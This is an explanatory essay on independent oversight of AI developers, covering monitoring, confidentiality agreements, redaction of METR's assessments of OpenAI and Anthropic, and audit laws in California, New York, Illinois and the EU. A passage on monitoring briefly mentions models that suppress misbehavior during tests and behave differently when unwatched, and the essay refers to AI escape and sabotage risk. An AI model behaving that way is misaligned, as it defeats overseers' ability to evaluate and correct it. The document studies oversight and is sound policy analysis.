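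Continuous monitoring checks a model's behavior in real use, much as daily backtesting does for a bank's trading model. OpenAI said it would keep running automated attacks on GPT-5.6 after release to look for ways around its safeguards. Reading a random sample of conversations isn't enough to find rare failures. If 100 of a day's 10 million conversations go badly wrong, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has about a 1% chance of seeing one. Companies therefore use software to pick out suspicious conversations, and someone has to check how many failures it misses.

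Assessors disagree about how much monitoring can achieve. Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, told Krywko that assessors need to sample a model's behavior when it doesn't detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen. His objection is strongest for harms such as a weapon attack, where finding out afterwards is too late. For more common failures, Chiodo's approach could catch behavior that a model suppresses during tests, if the company keeps complete records.

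## Confidentiality, redaction and what the public gets to read

An assessor who finds a serious fault in a private model may need the company's permission to tell anyone. Trade-secret law gives companies some of this control, but most of it comes from contracts, whose terms vary a lot.

### Trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements

In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets a company sue people who improperly obtain or reveal its trade secrets. It doesn't stop anyone from working out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. So someone who sends a chatbot 5,000 prompts and publishes the worst answers probably hasn't broken trade-secret law, although the developer's terms of use may forbid the testing.

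The act also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of the law. An assessor who discovered that an AI developer was breaking the law could use this exception. It doesn't cover disclosures about a model that is dangerous but legal.

Assessors usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) to see more than a customer can. An NDA defines which information is confidential, what the assessor may use it for and how long the duty lasts. It usually exempts information that is already public. What matters most to readers is whether it also covers conclusions the assessor draws from confidential information. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under what it calls a standard NDA, and OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information.

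Confidentiality also restricts who can talk to whom inside the assessor's organization. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they refer to unreleased models by codenames. This reduces the risk of leaks but probably also means fewer colleagues can check the work.

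### Court orders in New Jersey

A court can make a company show its software to an opponent's experts, normally under a protective order that limits who can see the material and what they can do with it. The limits can be as strict as an NDA's, but a judge sets them and can change them.

In *State v. Chun*, drivers accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine used in New Jersey. The manufacturer, Draeger, at first resisted releasing the source code, but two software firms eventually examined it, one for each side. Base One, the drivers' firm, criticized much of the programming, including the way the machine averaged its readings. The machine averaged the first two readings, then averaged that result with the third, and so on, so the last reading counted for half of the final average. With readings of 8, 8, 8 and 12, this method gives 10, while the ordinary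 average is 9.

The New Jersey Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that the breath-testing machine was generally reliable but accepted that one software error mattered. If a driver's first two breath samples disagreed and the machine took a third, the program could report the wrong result. The court ordered the state to correct the software and provided a formula for recalculating affected results by hand. Testing the machine on thousands of drivers who needed only two samples would not have revealed the error.

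In *State v. Pickett*, a Jersey City murder case, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a mixture of several people's DNA includes a suspect's. The defense asked for the source code. The developer, Cybergenetics, offered to let experts look at it under supervision and take handwritten notes, with a $1 million penalty for a breach. Reading all of the program's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour, a rate mentioned in the case, would take about eight and a half years of full-time work, so experts also need to search the code and run it.

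In 2021 an appeals court ruled that the defense was entitled to have experts inspect TrueAllele's code and the related documents under a suitable protective order. The court didn't decide whether TrueAllele was reliable.

A New York case shows the value and the main drawback of a protective order. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the city's crime laboratory to give a defendant's expert the code for its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool. The expert, Nathaniel Adams, found that the program discarded some data in a way its users might not notice. The protective order kept the code secret from everyone else, including other defendants whose cases had relied on the program, until the news organization ProPublica persuaded the judge to lift it in 2017.

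### Safe harbors for uninvited testers

Most people who test AI models have no contract with the developer beyond the terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) argue that those terms deter useful research, because a company can suspend or sue someone who was only checking whether a safeguard works. They ask companies to promise two safe harbors. The legal one would protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits if they follow rules on disclosing what they find. The technical one would protect their accounts from suspension, perhaps by letting universities or another independent body decide who counts as a researcher.

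Legal protection alone is little use to a tester whose account the company closes. Some companies already had legal safe harbors, mostly written for people looking for ordinary security bugs. OpenAI extended its own to cover research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal. But several companies reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith, so the protection is weakest for researchers whose findings most embarrass the company.

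The law has been slow to fill the gap. In October 2024 US copyright authorities declined to exempt AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks, partly because the obstacles researchers described came from contracts and account suspensions rather than from the ban. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programs that pay people to report security flaws, published a standard safe harbor for AI research. Clients that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing. Such a safe harbor protects outside testers, but it doesn't give them any new access or release invited assessors from NDAs.

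### Who can block a report

Four arrangements from 2026 gave developers different powers over what assessors published.

OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone. It still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

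Anthropic had even broader rights over a review published in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company could veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

| Assessment | Company's power over publication | Effect |
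| --- | --- | --- |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the text | No change to conclusions |
| METR's review for Anthropic, October | Anthropic could veto or redact | No redactions, minor changes |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, November | Anthropic could redact but not veto | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, announced in November | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays | Too early to judge |

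Anthropic removed nothing from the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, though it had a veto, and removed a great deal from the embedded team's review, where it had none. The difference makes sense because Jurkovic and colleagues had read only Anthropic's internal risk report, while the embedded team saw far more that a competitor would want. Deeper access gives an assessor better evidence, but more of that evidence is likely to be secret.

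A veto is still the most harmful of these powers, because readers can't tell how often a company uses it. Suppose assessors write ten reviews, three of them critical, and the company blocks two of the critical ones. The public sees eight reviews, only one of them critical, and the assessors can truthfully write in all eight that the company made no redactions.

Short delays do less damage, but a report held back for three months may describe a model that people have already used heavily or that the developer has already replaced. OpenAI can only request a delay, so the assessor can refuse.

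### METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic is moving

The fullest test of redaction without a veto came on November 5, 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new AI. If each model helps build the next, progress could become too fast for outsiders to check.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use inside Anthropic. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

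According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR got more access than it expected. Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. A company with no veto over conclusions can still influence a report by removing a question, and readers know about this case only because METR disclosed it.

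Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The answer depends a lot on how METR analyzed it:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
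| --- | --- |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analyzing them | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Scores from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. It doesn't cover the choice of which models to include or what to assume about the difficulty of the tasks. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR offers two possible explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would exaggerate the later speedup, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

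METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's speed doubled, for example, it would have reached only about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. One researcher considered hiring the biggest cause. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Faster individual work may not speed up research by the same amount, because a researcher who can write an experiment in an hour may still have to wait days for it to run.

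METR reported that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. The redacted material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of possible bottlenecks. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) lists as one of the central conclusions that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, and he regrets that Anthropic had removed the analysis behind it. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, is AI systems building better AI systems.) He thinks the public benchmark argument is only the part of the case that METR was allowed to make.

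He may be right that the hidden evidence is stronger, but a skeptic cannot check this. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. Another expert reading the same material might well have settled on 1.5. The estimate of about 2 is credible because METR had unusual access and was frank about its doubts, but it deserves less confidence than a result readers could reproduce.

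### What Anthropic had said in August

The assessment also revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In the public version, issued in August, the company said that its research was going considerably faster because of AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

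METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public wording, "less than two". That wording was consistent with the company's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the uncertainty in a way that made the situation sound calmer. Secrecy doesn't seem to explain the omission well, since disclosing that the figure might exceed 2 wouldn't help anyone train a model.

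The difference affected how people read the company's safety commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, agrees that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the assessment. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, she said that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy seemed to have been crossed already.

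### The argument over redaction

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. Anthropic gives the usual reasons, security and commercial sensitivity, for not publishing everything relevant to safety.

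The worry about helping competitors is partly a safety argument. If Anthropic has found ways to develop AI faster, publishing them could speed up the whole industry while its own chief executive is calling for a slowdown. But a company protecting a valuable secret would make the same argument, and outsiders can't separate the two motives. Either way, the argument supports withholding technical details from the public, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold them from officials who can keep them confidential.

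On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs a UK parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White, who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), citing commercial sensitivity and the risk of accelerating other developers. White acknowledged that withholding the material made METR's work hard to verify and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

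Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted that there was a case against publication and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety. Anthropic may reasonably fear a leak from a committee of politicians, but it could let them read the report under supervision, as Florida's modeling companies do with their models for hurricane inspectors. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to obtain the full report too, by subpoena if necessary.

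Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The article appeared on the law and policy site Just Security a week after Anthropic announced METR's new access. METR's position gives some grounds for that doubt. It acknowledged in November that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. In its earlier exercise with four developers, METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them on capability or safety, though readers might have found those comparisons the most useful part.

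Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't create justified trust in AI developers, because many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential. Defenders of confidentiality can point to other industries, where auditors read private material and publish a conclusion. For example, few investors ever see the working papers behind a company's audited accounts.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which Cotra wrote in a personal capacity before the November assessment, explains why that comparison may not hold for AI. Financial auditors apply settled rules, so a reader knows roughly what a clean opinion means. But there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Cotra argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to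 rely on opaque judgments, and that other researchers need to see the evidence so they can argue about what it means.

The best argument against heavy redaction is that it excludes outside researchers who could help interpret the evidence. The public loses little from a hidden measurement when everyone agrees how to interpret it, but in METR's case even the people who had seen the evidence disagreed, so outside researchers might have improved the estimate.

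### Partial remedies

The easiest remedy is to tell readers that something is missing. METR's current terms let it disclose whether Anthropic used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material. Its November report also has a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Readers can then trust the conclusions that rest on public evidence and be more careful with the others.

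A list of what the company removed is more useful than a bare statement that something was removed, because it leaves readers much less to wonder about. After METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato listed the omissions in a reply to a reader: details of a checklist on OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. He said that none of them affected the conclusions.

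A statement about redactions should also cover evidence that was never in the draft, because a company that only summarizes its evidence has no details to redact. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February report, says that the report contained no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on private tests, monitoring and a staff survey, which it only summarized, and METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate.

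A reviewer who reads both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can judge whether the cuts were fair, and can object if the company removes an embarrassing result and calls it a trade secret. Anthropic gave METR both versions of its risk report, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). This arrangement works less well when the company is redacting the reviewer's own report, because the reviewer has to complain about a company it still needs access from. A second reader with no continuing relationship with the company would be in a better position to object.

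Giving the full text to a regulator solves more of the problem if the regulator has staff who can understand it and the power to act on it. Otherwise it only adds another group of people who know something the public doesn't. Redactions could also expire. A training method that is valuable in November may be common knowledge a year later, and publishing it then would let researchers check whether METR's judgment was sound. Companies could agree to the date in advance, and would then need a new reason to keep anything secret for longer.

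### What developers publish without an assessor

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, from training data to how people use the models. In the edition published in December 2025, the average score for 13 companies was 41. IBM scored 95, ahead of Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Among the best-known developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14.

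The average had been 58 in 2024, but the researchers changed many of the questions and made them harder, so the drop doesn't by itself show that companies became more secretive. Comparisons within one year are safer. Developers were generally least open about their training data, the computing power they used, and the effects of their models after release.

The index rewards disclosure without checking its accuracy, so a company could score well with detailed but inaccurate answers. A low score is easier to interpret because it means that outsiders have little to check. IBM was the only company to disclose enough for outside researchers to reproduce its training data, and it also gave outside parties such as auditors access to the data. IBM's lead suggests that some of the other companies' secrecy is a choice, though a company competing to build the most capable models probably has more to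 lose from openness.

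## Laws that require audits or allow inspection

AI developers have mostly given assessors access voluntarily, on terms the developers negotiated, but new laws are starting to limit that choice. California and New York require developers to publish information about severe risks. Illinois will also require them to hire an auditor, and the European Union can demand access to the model itself.

| Law | Main demand | Start | Who checks the developer |
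| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | January 2026 | No routine outside check |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | January 2027 | A new state office |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish the same documents and hire an auditor every year | January 2028 for frameworks and audits | An auditor the developer chooses |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors must meet state standards and register | 2028 and 2029 | Nobody, unless the developer or another law calls for an audit |
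| EU AI Act | Give officials information and access to the model on request | August 2026 for enforcement | The European Commission or its experts |

### Publishing in California and New York

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize its tests for catastrophic risk whenever it releases a new model. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and the largest must also regularly send the office summaries of the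 risks from models they use internally. The public can't get these reports or summaries through a records request. The law also protects whistleblowers, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that bring it close to SB 53. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) sets out the remaining differences. Developers have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident, and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The largest developers will pay for a new oversight office that reports to the state's superintendent of financial services, according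 to the text from the New York State Senate. The Department of Financial Services can also write detailed rules, a broad power that SB 53 doesn't give California's emergency office. This power may matter more than the shorter deadline, because the department already supervises banks and insurers and is used to asking for evidence.

Neither law requires an audit. Developers have to describe how they use outside assessors and how far those assessors were involved with each new model, but they could probably comply by saying that assessors were not involved at all. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the approach as trusting companies to manage their risks while government bodies verify their claims. So far the law relies much more on trust than on verification, and the Carnegie report argues that California needs to strengthen outside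 assessment.

In an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in February 2026 of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this, and the group replied that if the framework was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release (Fortune, 2026). The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's minimum as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. An auditor could have asked OpenAI's staff how they had interpreted the framework when they approved the model. Without an auditor, the public had to weigh OpenAI's denial against the claims of a group that had seen only the published documents.

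### The yearly audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the law is titled, uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53. A startup with little revenue is therefore exempt from the audit, even if its model is extremely capable and dangerous. Developers that cross the thresholds need an auditor from January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first crossing them, whichever is later.

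The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the part of the act on frameworks, risk summaries and honest statements. This part requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so the auditor has to compare what the company promised with what it did. If a developer promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every new model for two weeks before release, the auditor can check the contracts and dates to see whether they had the full two weeks. A promise only to "consider" outside testing leaves the auditor almost nothing to check. Developers also risk a penalty for breaking their frameworks, which gives them a good reason to choose the vaguer wording.

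This audit covers the company's conduct, so a company could pass it with an unsafe model. The auditor also doesn't have to check directly whether the company obeyed the rules on incident reports and whistleblower protections, because those are in other parts of the act.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety doesn't have settled ones yet. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety. An accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring a few specialists, which might work well if they have enough influence over the audit's conclusion.

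The act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. But the developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Those precautions are reasonable for a model's parameters but excessive for the minutes of a meeting, and the act lets the developer decide when to apply them. The act also doesn't mention interviews or a right to query the model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but the act's use of the word "materials" makes this unnecessarily hard to argue.

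The act lets the developer choose and pay the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the audit's results.

The report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls, name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and explain their method and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs it. The explanation of method may be the most useful part for outsiders, because it should show whether the auditor did more than read documents.

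Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". It can redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It must also send the same redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. If officials ask to see the report, the act still entitles them only to a redacted version.

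That is the act's worst flaw. Officials could keep the removed passages confidential. The act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected officials to have one sometimes. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, and the attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit. But the attorney general needs a reason to sue, and the best reason might be in a passage the developer removed.

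Penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue for them. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. If an audit cost $2 million in fees and staff time, paying the fine for a first violation would be cheaper, but the embarrassment would probably cost the company more.

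The audit could still do a lot of good. Cooley, a law firm that advises technology companies, says the act moves from asking developers to document their safety processes to making them show that the processes work. It warns clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between policy and practice. For the public, exposing those gaps is the purpose of an audit. The danger is that companies will respond by keeping the most revealing discussions under legal privilege. Cooley suggests that they review privilege before their first audit.

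### California's rules for auditors

California has begun regulating AI auditors before requiring audits. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an auditor every year. On September 9, 2026, he signed two narrower bills, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

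SB 813 creates a kind of official recommendation for assessors. By January 1, 2028, a state agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess the risks of AI systems and stay independent of the companies they assess. The agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary, and the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) does not require developers to use one of these organizations or undergo an audit.

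An earlier, more ambitious version would have created a new state commission to write two sets of standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. One set covered legal compliance, and the other was for systems that go well beyond it. The higher standard could have given careful developers something to advertise. The remaining incentive is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognized standard counts as relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. That seems about right, since a developer shouldn't escape responsibility for a disaster just because it passed an audit the year before.

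AB 1405 has more force because, from January 1, 2029, it bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the definition as an audit of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. That would probably include a check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework but not a test of whether its model can help design a virus, so much of the work that groups like METR do may fall outside the law.

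Registered auditors can't review their own work or assign the audit to someone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. They also can't negotiate for a job there during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking one for a year afterwards, but the final law doesn't, so an auditor can apply as soon as the report is finished. The report must describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. It goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

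The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, while OpenAI supported them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the association's objection that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, which could leave companies with conflicting rules. SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits prepared for similar requirements. International agreement could also take many years.

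### The EU's power to inspect a model

The EU's AI Act lets officials inspect the model itself. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

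The Commission can first demand documents and information. If those don't show whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means, but it has to give its reasons. A panel of scientists can prompt an investigation by sending the Commission an alert. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

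Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the largest single penalty in Illinois. The developer also doesn't choose the experts, so these powers are much closer to a bank examiner's than to any in the state laws.

The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 also provides for outside evaluators. Developers can sign the code to help show that they comply with the act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A developer that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test any model with systemic risk. It can skip this if the model is similar in safety to one it has already assessed, or if an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working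 days, found no one suitable.

Both exceptions are understandable, because few groups can do this work and repeating every test for a minor update would waste their time. But the developer is the first to judge whether its new model is "similar", so a series of small upgrades could add up to a very different model without a new outside evaluation.

By early December 2026 the Commission's enforcement powers were only four months old, too new to judge by results. The Commission doesn't have to announce that it has asked a developer for information, so the public may learn about some investigations only if they end in a fine or an order.

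### New York City's missing audits

Older laws provide better evidence of what happens when audits are required. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, applies to employers that use certain software to choose whom to hire or promote. These employers must have an independent bias audit of the software from the past year and post a summary of it online.

The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a low ratio can keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

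For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the disclosures required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers have to give job applicants. Fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit, but the rest did not necessarily break the law. It applies only when software substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that concludes its managers have the final say can post nothing, without explaining why.

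A job applicant can't tell whether a silent employer doesn't use hiring software, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is hiding a bad audit. This is Dye's problem of firms that may have nothing to report. Requiring every large employer to post a one-line statement on whether it uses hiring software would have made silence about audits much more informative.

The city also did little to check whether companies complied. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. Complaints were unlikely to work well because most applicants don't know that software rejected them. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of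 noncompliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

Illinois should avoid the worst of this. Its thresholds depend on computing power and revenue rather than an employer's view of its own managers, and only a handful of companies will meet them. From January 2027 those companies must also file disclosure statements, and the state will publish a list of who has filed. The public can use that list to check whether each company has posted an audit by early 2029.

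### Yearly audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act also makes clear which companies must be audited. It requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission publishes the names of those it has designated. The audits cover duties such as assessing the risks a service creates and keeping a public archive of advertisements. Most of the designated companies published their first audit reports in late 2024, so companies seem to complete audits when a serious regulator clearly lists who must have them.

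The auditors were also willing to criticize, and gave several platforms a negative overall opinion. Under the Commission's audit rules, a single failed duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that meets 39 of 40 duties gets the same overall opinion as one that meets none. Only the conclusions on each duty distinguish the two.

A platform must explain within a month how it will act on the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It can remove confidential material from the report it publishes, but it must send the Commission the complete version and explain the cuts. Illinois could fix its own law by copying this rule.

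The audits are weakest at judging whether a company has properly assessed its effect on elections or teenagers' mental health, because nobody has agreed on what a good assessment looks like. The duty to assess such effects is also the one that matters most for AI. Auditors can much more easily check whether an advertising archive exists and whether its search function works. Daphne Keller, who studies platform law at Stanford, argued in 2024 that audits push platforms towards whatever they can standardize and count, at the expense of careful judgment. AI developers could react in the same way by running more tests that produce numbers and fewer open-ended investigations.

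The audits required by the EU's Digital Services Act haven't replaced public investigations. The first fine under the act, €120 million for X in December 2025, followed a two-year investigation by the European Commission. The fine covered X's paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data.

### Federal proposals and the fight over state laws

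As of early December 2026, Congress had not required AI audits nationwide or overridden the state laws. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would go further than any state has. Developers of the most advanced models would have to join a Department of Energy testing program before releasing them and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Those that released a model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in early January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.

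The Trump administration has focused on overriding state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and DWT thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. In a later policy framework, the White House called for a federal law to override state rules on AI development. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court to strike the laws down or Congress to override them. Congress has been reluctant. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

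Most of the other participants also want national rules. Newsom called for them when he signed the auditor laws, and OpenAI asked Congress the same day for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements. In the meantime, OpenAI favors "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that become a national standard in practice. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the three state laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements, apart from the Illinois audit. The usual complaint about a patchwork of state laws is therefore fairly weak here. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury, will meet the deadlines in all three states.

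Expertise is a better reason for federal rules. Judging whether a model helps people build weapons can require classified information, which a state emergency agency normally can't see. It's also odd for one state to decide how companies based elsewhere must prove their models are safe for the whole country.

But developers could follow federal rules even if Congress leaves the state laws in place. All three states can let developers follow suitable federal rules on incident reporting instead of the state's rules. Illinois also requires those federal rules to include independent audits at least about as strict as its own, so a serious federal law would cause little conflict. If Congress overrides the state laws before 2028 and doesn't require audits itself, the Illinois audits will never begin.

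## Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois will let AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, as listed companies do with the accountants who check their books. This gives auditors a reason to be lenient, because a client that dislikes an honest report can hire someone else next year.

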